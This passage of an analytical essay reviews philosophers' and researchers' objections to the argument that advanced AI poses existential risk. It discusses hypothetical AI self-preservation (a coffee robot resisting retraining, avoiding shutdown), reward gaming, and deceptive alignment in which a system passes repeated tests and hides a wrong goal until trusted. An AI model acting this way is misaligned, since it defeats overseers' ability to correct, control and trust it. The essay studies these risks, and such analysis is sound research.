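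Mitchell returned to that claim in December 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in full and summarizes instrumental convergence, including the qualification that an agent seeks survival and resources only as long as they help it reach its final goal. Few skeptics have described the two ideas this carefully. But she then says that, in keeping with the thesis, people imagine a machine that becomes superintelligent "without having any of its own goals or values" and waits for humans to insert some. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this, as his footnote about the difficulty of choosing a system's goal makes clear.

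Mitchell's claim that goals can't easily be inserted therefore agrees with Bostrom and is hardly reassuring. If people can't choose a machine's goals, they have to hope that its upbringing gives it good ones, and human upbringing produces some very clever people with terrible aims.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell gives the example of a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backward.

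Suppose a machine earns 1 point per meter, loses 10 for each knock on its front bumper, and hits something every 20 meters. Over 20 meters, driving forward earns 20 − 10 = 10 points and driving backward earns 20. Now suppose the machine understands its owner perfectly, and so knows that he doesn't want it backing into his furniture either. If it cares only about points, it will still drive backward, and its understanding will mainly help it predict when he will be out of the room.

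Mitchell mostly misses this distinction in her 2022 essay. She writes that alignment researchers fear the machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do", though Carlsmith had written a year earlier that he expected capable systems to discern it very well. She calls a grasp of humanlike concepts an essential first step toward teaching machines ethics. This is plausible, but a machine that had taken this step would understand ethics without necessarily acting on it. Russell is partly to blame for the confusion, because the climate system in his example "believes the solution" is to remove people, which makes the disaster sound like a misreading of the instructions.

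Mitchell's 2019 article comes closer to an answer, because it counts values among the things general intelligence requires. If that is right, nothing could understand people as well as we do without sharing some of our concerns. Mitchell acknowledges that she can't prove her view of general intelligence, and her evidence comes entirely from humans. In 2022 she added that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence separate from goals and values. But those sciences study evolved creatures, the same unusual sample that leads other people to expect machines to crave power.

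*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) examines better evidence against orthogonality, offered by the philosopher Peter Railton, who points out that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and to other features of the world may depend on each other, so a machine couldn't easily lose the first ability without damaging the second. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about what a system wants, and a system could write superb ethics papers without wanting to act on them. Psychopaths could also be evidence for Dung's view, if some of them understand morality perfectly well and remain unmoved by it.

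Dung concedes that even if the orthogonality thesis is true, the risk argument could fail if highly intelligent systems usually had good goals. He doubts that they do, because reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless. But he leaves open whether this also holds for a system that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

Language models partly support Mitchell's view. They learned from human culture, roughly as she said a general intelligence would have to, and they usually interpret requests sensibly. But developers can train the same model either to refuse a dangerous request or to carry it out, without making it much less capable. That would be difficult if values and intelligence were as closely linked as she believes.

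### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun argued against the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on June 22, 2023. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

One viewer recalled Mitchell saying that a superintelligent machine would know what we want, and gave the usual reply that it might know and not care. Another viewer thought that both Mitchell and LeCun expected intelligence alone to give machines the right values. That doesn't fit LeCun's published view that engineers have to supply the goals.

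The two skeptics' positions are hard to combine. LeCun's plan requires engineers to write objectives and guardrails into a machine, and Mitchell thinks objectives can't easily be inserted, so his plan is unlikely to work if she is right. If it does work, a machine's goals are separable from its intelligence after all. LeCun and Mitchell can reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, but readers can't count both reasons as support for it.

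At the start, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end. The technology blog Global Nerdy puts the skeptics' gain at 4% and says this won them the debate. On either figure, more than 60% of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat.

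The vote is weak evidence of how listeners judged the two theses. Someone who worried about terrorists using AI could support the resolution while rejecting both. Mitchell's published arguments may also have moved some listeners toward the skeptics while others moved the opposite way, and a small net change would hide this.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers then at Eindhoven University of Technology, have a more formal objection. They think that the risk argument uses one word in two senses, as this argument does: feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true on some reading of "light", but no single reading makes both true. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for risk like this:

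1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, raised to a much higher level. In the second premise, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal the system takes as given. They think that both premises are true when read this way, but that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

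Müller and Cannon first consider whether the argument works if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, so a machine that far exceeded people in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. The second premise then looks doubtful.

Müller and Cannon next consider instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already have it at a superhuman level, but they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step back from the game and consider its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People often step back in this way. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to take this wider view should also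 be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Proponents readily suppose it could realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but they don't suppose it could realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its realizations would stop there, and conclude that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

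This is a serious challenge, but they acknowledge that they could well be wrong, that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do enormous damage, and that existential risk is worth investigating. Cannon also took the paper to LessWrong, where most readers would probably disagree, and asked in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* what the two of them might have missed.

Their reconstruction is less satisfactory. It omits instrumental convergence from its premises, although they discuss it later, so it doesn't explain why a machine that counts sand grains would harm anyone. The first premise also assumes that people would lose control, which is much of what the risk argument is meant to establish. And they write that the orthogonality thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", which Bostrom never claimed.

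The ambiguity also doesn't arise in Carlsmith's version, because he lists the abilities he means and asks what a system with a flawed goal would do with them. Müller and Cannon submitted their paper in January 2021, so they can't be faulted for not answering him. They found a flaw in one way of stating the argument, but a more careful statement avoids it.

### Why a machine might reflect and still not change

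Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied to Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He also discusses each of the four possible reasons Müller and Cannon gave for why a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal.

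| Possible reason | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, it can think about anything that people can |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It probably would sometimes, though how often is unclear |
| It reflects but doesn't revise them | Yes, except in unusual situations |
| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | No, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

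His case depends on the third row. Suppose a machine devoted to making paper clips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paper clips. By that standard it does better to keep its goal, as the coffee robot did better to resist retraining. Häggström does describe an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ of them if the first machine changes its goal. The first machine then rewrites its goal at once, because that yields more paper clips.

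Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. In the Go example, the program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer is no whenever the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent program will be less likely to get this wrong. If "bad" instead means "causes suffering", the program can conclude that killing everyone would be bad, but this gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

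Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply. They allowed that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but said that anyone relying on this would have to show it was possible, and that the risk argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Their second claim seems mistaken, because a machine that sees what is right but pursues something else would be an instance of the orthogonality thesis.

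Häggström's defense also has a weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paper clip machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paper clips. By that reasoning, no machine could count as a counterexample, since any change of goal would show that its original goal was something else. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

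People often don't seem to have fixed final goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we really want, while Dung suggests that our true final goals may be more like the need for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Both explanations are possible, but neither shows that a trained system would be more like the paper clip machine than like a person. If it were more like a person, it might well reconsider its goals, as Müller and Cannon say, but it might also reason its way out of good ones.

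### Would moral truth help?

Müller and Cannon's hope would be better founded if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would have to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument. Since nobody can rule it out, he thinks it should lower our estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

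Each claim has considerable support on its own. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality leaned toward moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41% leaned toward internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. The survey doesn't show how many accepted both.

Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect us. Suppose a machine says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paper clips. An internalist would conclude that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, since it had no motivation to refrain. That conclusion affects only how we describe the machine and wouldn't prevent the deaths.

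A machine that followed the moral truth might still not be safe for us. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of how, if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might rearrange all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

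Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goal might change over time until it reaches a stable one. If orthogonality holds, almost any goal could be stable, and if the Tall Order holds, only one could. But there could be a moderate number of stable goals, some much better for people than others. Developers would then have less freedom in choosing a goal than Bostrom's thesis suggests, and would have to start the machine with a goal close enough to a good stable one.

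### From possible minds to products

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates defend a modest claim about which minds could exist, then rely on a stronger one about which minds people are likely to create. The author calls this a "switcheroo" and thinks it exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sympathetic to work on AI risk, has raised a similar worry. Carlsmith avoids the mistake by saying that Bostrom's thesis isn't enough. Russell came close to making it when he said that we lose if we give the wrong objective to a machine that outsmarts us, without saying how likely that was.

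In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the fear that an AI system told to make paper clips would take the order literally and seize the world's resources. They reply that nobody would give a system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot sent to buy paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. They say this would not be a matter of luck, because organizations normally adopt technology this way.

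This argument is compatible with both theses. It allows that a brilliant machine could have an absurd goal and that power could help it reach that goal, but holds that people would notice the absurdity before they gave the machine any power. In Carlsmith's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor deny Disempowerment and the part of Alignment Difficulty which claims that systems that would seek power in unintended ways will still look attractive to deploy. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power and want to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power. They recommend ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and the security principle of "least privilege", which would give a coffee robot access only to the kitchen.

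Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo has a strong safety culture and leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and then shut down. But they acknowledge in the same essay that social media went differently. Companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because social harms are hard to trace to an algorithm. Testing in use works well when failures are obvious, as a crash is. A system that gradually gained influence while doing its job well might cause harm much harder to trace.

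### Systems that behave well until trusted

The example of the robot at the store is easy to criticize because the robot misunderstands its instructions and misbehaves at the first opportunity. Carlsmith's agents, who behave well to get bananas, would buy the paper clips and obey the law because they would know that their chances of getting what they want depend on being trusted.

Suppose that of 100 hypothetical candidate systems, 70 want what their developers intended, 25 take commands too literally, and 5 have a wrong goal but understand that they are being tested. Early use exposes the 25, which cuts the share of faulty systems from 30% to about 7%. But the 5 with a wrong goal are still among the 75 that pass, and people now trust them more than before.

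Narayanan and Kapoor describe deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned until it has enough power, as a more sophisticated version of the concern, and note that leading models have already shown some deception. They call deceptive alignment "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on further defenses if the first one fails.

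Repeated checks could help a lot. If a deceptive system had to pass ten stages of increasing responsibility, and each had an independent 20% chance of exposing it, only about 11% of such systems would get through. But the chances may not be independent. A system that can tell when people are testing it could use the same trick at every stage, which would make ten tests little better than one. An engineer would need to know whether the checks are independent and how often each succeeds, and using the word "mere" assumes encouraging answers.

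Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the most worrying kind of agent would work. They agree that using reinforcement learning to maximize a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misbehavior, such as the boat that circled for points. Still, they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They may be right about agents as limited as the boat, but their argument is less convincing for a system that understands its situation well enough to pass as helpful, because such a system is already assumed to be effective.

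*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further observations settled the matter. This position is more careful than calling the danger absurd, and it is a reason to keep researching the risk. Some of the essay's critics have been less careful. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular "primarily because people would like it to be true", including the reply's own author. Like Andreessen's remarks about his opponents' motives, this suggestion has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

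### Alignment as one defense among many

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their current position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organization, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on those capabilities.

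They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure progress toward it to give society early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced in open-ended research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on this kind of research and its performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved rapidly. If the gap lasts, people will have longer to find out how these systems behave before depending on them. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

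In this essay, alignment is only one part of "a broad portfolio of defenses". Kapoor and colleagues say that resilience, society's ability to limit damage, is the most neglected part and must become central. Resilience is a better answer to the patient system than the robot at the store, because it doesn't depend on catching every bad system in advance. Secure power stations and well-defended computer networks would make a takeover harder whatever goals a machine had and however well it had hidden them.

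In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and the open release of models as ways to build resilience, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever existed, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

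## Critics who take the arguments in their strongest form

Narayanan and Kapoor leave both theses unchallenged and ask what else would have to go wrong. A few philosophers and AI researchers have examined the argument itself for a step that fails. Most of them don't think the risk is negligible. Christian Tarsney defends part of the argument, Ben Garfinkel supports the growth of AI safety as a field, and Alexander Turner proved the theorem about shutdown that he now advises people not to rely on.

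### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's other values would keep him from robbing a bank. Gallow gives a second reason why an agent might not pursue something useful, which is that the attempt may not be worth it. Being a billionaire would probably help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time that he values more than the money and might well fail.

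He thinks the word "incentivized" hides this difference. Someone who says that an AI will be incentivized to gain resources may mean that having them would be useful to it, or that trying to get them would be rational once the AI has taken account of the costs, the risks and its other options. It is easy to defend the first claim and then predict behavior as if one had established the second.

Carlsmith argues that a superhuman machine might gain power as easily as a person crosses the street to collect a billion-dollar check. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks of seeking power will be small is assuming something about the machine's desires, which orthogonality warns us not to do. Gallow is only partly right. A machine devoted to calculating pi might prefer not to spend a minute on anything else, but greater ability also makes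 a plan quicker and less likely to fail, which reduces its drawbacks for almost any agent with a goal.

The bank and billion-dollar examples show that we can't tell from Goal Realization alone whether a machine would hold back, because that also depends on its other goals. They don't show that it would hold back, since a machine might have no scruples and plenty of time.

### Drawing desires at random

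Gallow also asks what we could predict if we knew nothing about what a machine wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come from a random draw. The draw gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. It favors no outcome, and one number gives no information about the others. He doubts that real systems would get their desires like this, but grants it for the sake of argument.

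In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Biases appear when she has more options or a series of choices. For example, she is biased toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later pick A or B, or change them in a way that guarantees she will pick A. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires, so if each ending is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps them two times out of three.

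She also leans toward choices that lead to further choices. If she must take one of five prizes, offered one per day, she takes the first only if she wants it most, so she waits four times out of five. Finally, she leans toward acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value that averages many of her desires, so it is rarely the best or worst option, while an act with one certain result more often is.

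These biases differ from a bias toward survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play, because playing may lead to more choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

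The best reply is that Sia's desires are stranger than those of any agent that developers would want to build. She could love a world in which she cures a disease by pressing a red button and hate one in which she cures it by pressing a blue button, because she values each world separately. An agent whose goal is to cure diseases would value the two worlds about equally. It cares about the result and will take whatever route leads there, and money or computing power is useful for many goals of this kind. Gallow chose his setup because real agents may care how they spend their time. He could answer that any narrower assumption about desires needs evidence, and he ends by calling for research of that kind.

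His result supports Bostrom on one point, that agents tend to protect their goals, but other philosophers dispute even this. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational for failing to pursue it. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but the coffee robot still has its goal when it decides whether to allow retraining. If it chooses by expected reward, it will prevent the retraining, even if allowing it wouldn't be irrational.

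Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. A defender of Bostrom's argument could avoid this difficulty by dropping the notion of promotion and comparing the expected payoffs of an agent's options.

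### Two options that power cannot rank

Tarsney compares options in this way. He wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. He also draws the agent's goals at random, but assigns values only to final outcomes, so different routes can lead to the same result.

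In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will even take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the simple case, because an agent that stays alive can choose to do nothing, with much the same result as if it were dead.

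Gallow objected that a similar definition makes the thesis true but uninteresting, since birthday candles are also useful if they cost nothing. Tarsney replies that even a simple result can explain why an agent would take risks for power. But he acknowledges that real choices rarely fit the simple case, because nearly every option rules out something that another allows.

His proof that some options can't be ranked uses only four outcomes. Suppose the world will end up in state A, B, C or D, and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto rules out one state and gives each of the others a one-in-three chance. A boost raises one state's chance to one in two and gives each of the others a one-in-six chance.

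| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one state is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one state is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent only needs to avoid one bad state, so it takes the veto. The other agent wants one good state, so it takes the boost. Unless we know something about an agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power in a way that predicts its choice.

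Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that could bring about any state with certainty would have an expected value of 1 in both rows, the highest possible. If its power were slightly less than absolute, its chosen state might have a 95% chance, with the other three sharing the remaining 5%. The agent that is hard to please would then get 0.95, nearly twice what the boost offers, and would have reason to take considerable risks to get it. The easily pleased agent would get only about 0.98, less than the 1 it already gets from the veto. Even near-absolute power is therefore unattractive to an agent that can get what it wants without it, an exception Tarsney allows for.

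One agent can also have power in this sense without anyone else having less. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. The argument for catastrophe works only if what a machine wants conflicts with what people will accept. Proponents can reply that they worry about exactly this case. Tarsney also gives them a good answer to Gallow's warning about likelihood, which is that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

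### How wrong does a goal have to be?

The severity of such a conflict depends on how far a machine's goals differ from ours. Thorstad reconstructs the usual case for catastrophe as an "argument from misalignment" with two premises: people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably pursue some things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He objects that "misaligned" has very different meanings in the two premises. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anybody.

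He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. Suppose people want a machine to score the loss of human control at −1,000,000. In "catastrophic underweighting", the machine gives it far too little weight, such as −10. In "rapid swamping", the machine scores the loss correctly but values something else so much that the loss no longer matters. If it gets a point for every paper clip, two million paper clips would outweigh the loss.

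The best reply is that slightly wrong values can have terrible results. The land-use machine that gave parks 0.9 times the weight of solar panels had nearly the right values, yet its best plan left no parks. But that result depended on a score, x + 0.9y, in which each unit of panels was worth as much as the one before. If the score is √x + 0.9√y instead, each further unit is worth less, and the best plan leaves about 4.5 of the 10 units as parks. A small error is therefore much more dangerous in a machine whose score keeps rising at the same rate as it gets more of something, and a proponent needs some reason to expect machines like that.

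Thorstad doesn't think the recorded failures give us reason to expect advanced systems to go badly wrong. In one case, an agent that was supposed to reduce the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. He accepts that advanced systems might acquire somewhat wrong goals, but argues that they have less room to go badly wrong as they become more capable and train in more varied environments. For example, he thinks a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is unlikely to conclude that the point of a game about opening chests is to collect keys.

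Broader training probably makes such mistakes rarer, but a rare mistake matters more in a system with more power. Thorstad is right that the tomato agent is poor evidence of a coming catastrophe, but the absence of a worse example doesn't do much to show safety either, because no system has yet had the power to produce one.

### What a chatbot's refusal tells us

To support his view, Thorstad questioned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which he calls far from the best. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumors to speed up the research, as the machine does in Russell's example. It refused, saying that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". Thorstad concludes that the model understood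 that it shouldn't pursue its goal at all costs.

The refusal is good evidence that the model doesn't take orders absurdly literally. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that it takes them that way, and that a literal-minded model would refuse only one time in five, while a sensible model would almost always refuse. After one refusal, our estimate falls to about 2%.

But suppose we worry that the model understands people well and has a wrong goal that it has reason to hide. Such a model would refuse about as reliably as a sensible one, so its refusals hardly change the 10%. Thorstad had accepted the reason shortly before, when he wrote that a system wanting to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

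His test was also easy. He described the monstrous plan himself and asked the model what it thought, but a system at work would have to notice the harm in its own plans. And he gave the model its "sole aim" in a prompt, after OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests. How a trained model interprets one badly worded order is weak evidence about whether its training rewarded the wrong thing.

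A better version of his argument starts from the fact that in many AI agents, a language model does the planning as well as the talking, so the moral understanding in its answers could also shape its actions. To test this, researchers would have to compare what the model says with what it does when a harmful shortcut would be useful, nobody has pointed out the harm, and the model has no sign that anyone is watching.

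### Dreamland and the old lady

Turner and colleagues' theorem seems to avoid this dispute about training because it covers reward functions of every kind. Thorstad argues that it supports the wrong premise. Avoiding shutdown is catastrophic only if the agent is doing something catastrophic, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. A preference for keeping options open also doesn't clearly favor getting rid of people, since, as Gallow observes, a world with fewer other agents might offer fewer choices.

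A proponent can reply that people control the off switch, so a machine might have to take power from them to keep running. This is plausible if the machine has no gentler way to protect itself, but it does not follow from the theorem, which treats a harmless escape and a violent one alike.

Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose again that an agent can choose shutdown or one of three other end states, and that only its final state matters. Now replace shutdown with Dreamland, a network of 97 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. It can move among these states but never leave the network. Dreamland now contains 97 of the 100 possible final states, so by the earlier reasoning, an agent with random rewards has a 97% chance of ending up there. If that reasoning is a good guide to behavior, designers could make machines safe by teaching them about Dreamland.

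If a clever agent would see different ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states isn't what matters, and we can't infer that an agent will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state. A proponent could reply that we should count only differences the agent is likely to care about. To an agent that wants paper clips, all 97 dream states are as worthless as shutdown, while the other three states may contain different numbers of paper clips. This reply makes shutdown unattractive again, but it depends on an assumption about what the agent wants.

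Thorstad's most important objection is that training doesn't assign rewards by shuffling them, so the proportion of shuffled reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of how a trained machine will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them he would prefer one of the crimes to helping her. That doesn't show he was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling.

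### Turner's own reservations

In May 2023 Turner made a more basic criticism of his own work, in a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the theorem. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason, which he also added to his TurnTrout review, is that a reward used in training doesn't determine what a system comes to pursue. So even a perfect count of reward functions would not be a count of the goals that systems end up with.

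Another limit described in the same post is that what is useful for most goals depends on what an agent can already do. Driving to the nearest airport is a good first step toward most places on Earth, unless you have a private jet that can fly from anywhere. It is therefore hard to foresee what would be useful to a machine with abilities we have never encountered.

The best defense is Turner's own follow-up paper with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumptions that agents choose optimally and see their whole environment. It requires only that an agent's decision-making be "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes.

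Suppose, for example, that an agent considers only two of the four end states, picked at random, and chooses the better one. It will often miss the best state, but averaged over all 24 ways of arranging its values, it still avoids shutdown three times in four. This answers the complaint that no real system is optimal, but not Thorstad's point about the old lady, because the calculation still assumes that every arrangement is equally likely.

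### What developers are likely to build

Garfinkel criticized this kind of counting six years before Thorstad's paper. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows that can each be open or shut, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations has them all shut. Yet nobody expects to fly with the windows open, because engineers don't choose designs at random. To predict what a technology will be like, we have to ask which designs its development favors.

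Garfinkel thinks AI development favors fairly safe designs because progress on alignment and progress on capability are "entangled". Suppose engineers train a house-cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust. It may throw out dusty valuables and tear open the couch cushions, so nobody would want to use it. To build a robot that even seems to be cleaning, engineers need better ways of conveying what people want, which is what alignment researchers work on. On this view, developers are unlikely to end up with a brilliant dust minimizer, because they would notice the problem long before the robot became brilliant.

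This is a better argument than trusting engineers to be sensible, because it explains why a badly misaligned system would also be hard to sell. But Garfinkel recognizes that it doesn't cover every case. People would notice a torn couch right away, whereas the faults in an AI system's plan for a city might take years to appear. He describes an "unhappy valley" in which alignment methods are good enough to make a system look useful but not to make it safe.

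Strong selection can also produce unexpected goals. Evolution favored humans who passed on their genes, yet people use birth control. Garfinkel discusses the worry that machine learning might similarly produce a system whose goals differ from those it was trained for, and that the system might hide the difference. He replies that if progress is gradual, we should see clumsy or minor deception before any that could be catastrophic. People would then "presumably or hopefully" not continue with systems that kept deceiving them.

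Narayanan and Kapoor have since noted that leading models do show some deception, so the early warning came much as Garfinkel expected. Developers have studied the problem but have kept releasing more capable models. Garfinkel's argument depends on developers solving the problem in time as well as noticing it.

### The famous objections, developed

Several of these arguments resemble remarks that LeCun, Zador and Pinker made in passing. The resemblance doesn't show that they had these arguments in mind, and crediting LeCun with Gallow's reasoning would be what Aikin and Casey call an iron man. But the comparison shows which remarks deserved a better answer than they got.

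| Remark | Best developed version | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: subgoals are weaker than hardwired objectives | Gallow on costs, Thorstad on other values | Useful things are not always worth pursuing |
| LeCun: trained systems act "with no regards to the objective" | Turner's reservations | The coffee model may not describe a trained system |
| LeCun: nobody would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes | Garfinkel on development | Obvious misalignment is unlikely to reach the market |
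| Zador: killing everyone is almost never the optimal plan | Thorstad on shutdown and disempowerment | Avoiding shutdown need not be catastrophic |
| Pinker: a brilliant machine wouldn't misunderstand us | Thorstad on language models | Literal-minded disasters are unlikely |
| Pinker's phone, LeCun's orangutans, Andreessen's toaster | None | Nothing about agents that plan |

LeCun's remark about subgoals can become a strong objection to Goal Pursuit. A subgoal is worth only what it adds to an agent's other goals, minus what the agent gives up to pursue it, so an agent will often not pursue things that would be useful to it. But LeCun was wrong to treat subgoals as weak in general, and the objection is weakest against the systems that worry people most. For Tarsney's hard-to-please agent, near-absolute power raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes gaining power almost as important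 as the goal itself.

His remark that trained systems don't consult their objective is better still, and Turner reached much the same view about his own theorem. But the remark doesn't refute the strongest form of the risk argument, which requires only that training has given the system some goal, even if that goal isn't reward.

Garfinkel turns the question about brakes into an argument by explaining why a system without them would be of little use. But his argument still doesn't cover a system whose faults nobody can see before release.

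Zador and Thorstad both point out that a machine can avoid shutdown without causing a catastrophe. Zador found this gap in Russell's argument, and Thorstad finds it in Turner's theorem. Zador's remark is no use as a calculation, though, because he counted scenarios and a machine doesn't pick a plan at random. The same objection applies to counting reward functions.

Pinker's confidence that a brilliant machine would have good sense is only partly justified. Language models have made it much harder to believe that a superintelligence would flood a town because it misunderstood an order. But Garfinkel, who doubts much of the classic argument, cites orthogonality in rejecting the popular objection that a machine smart enough to turn us into paper clips would know better. Müller and Cannon ask whether such a machine would reconsider its goal, which is harder to answer but concerns what the machine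 would come to want, not what it would understand.

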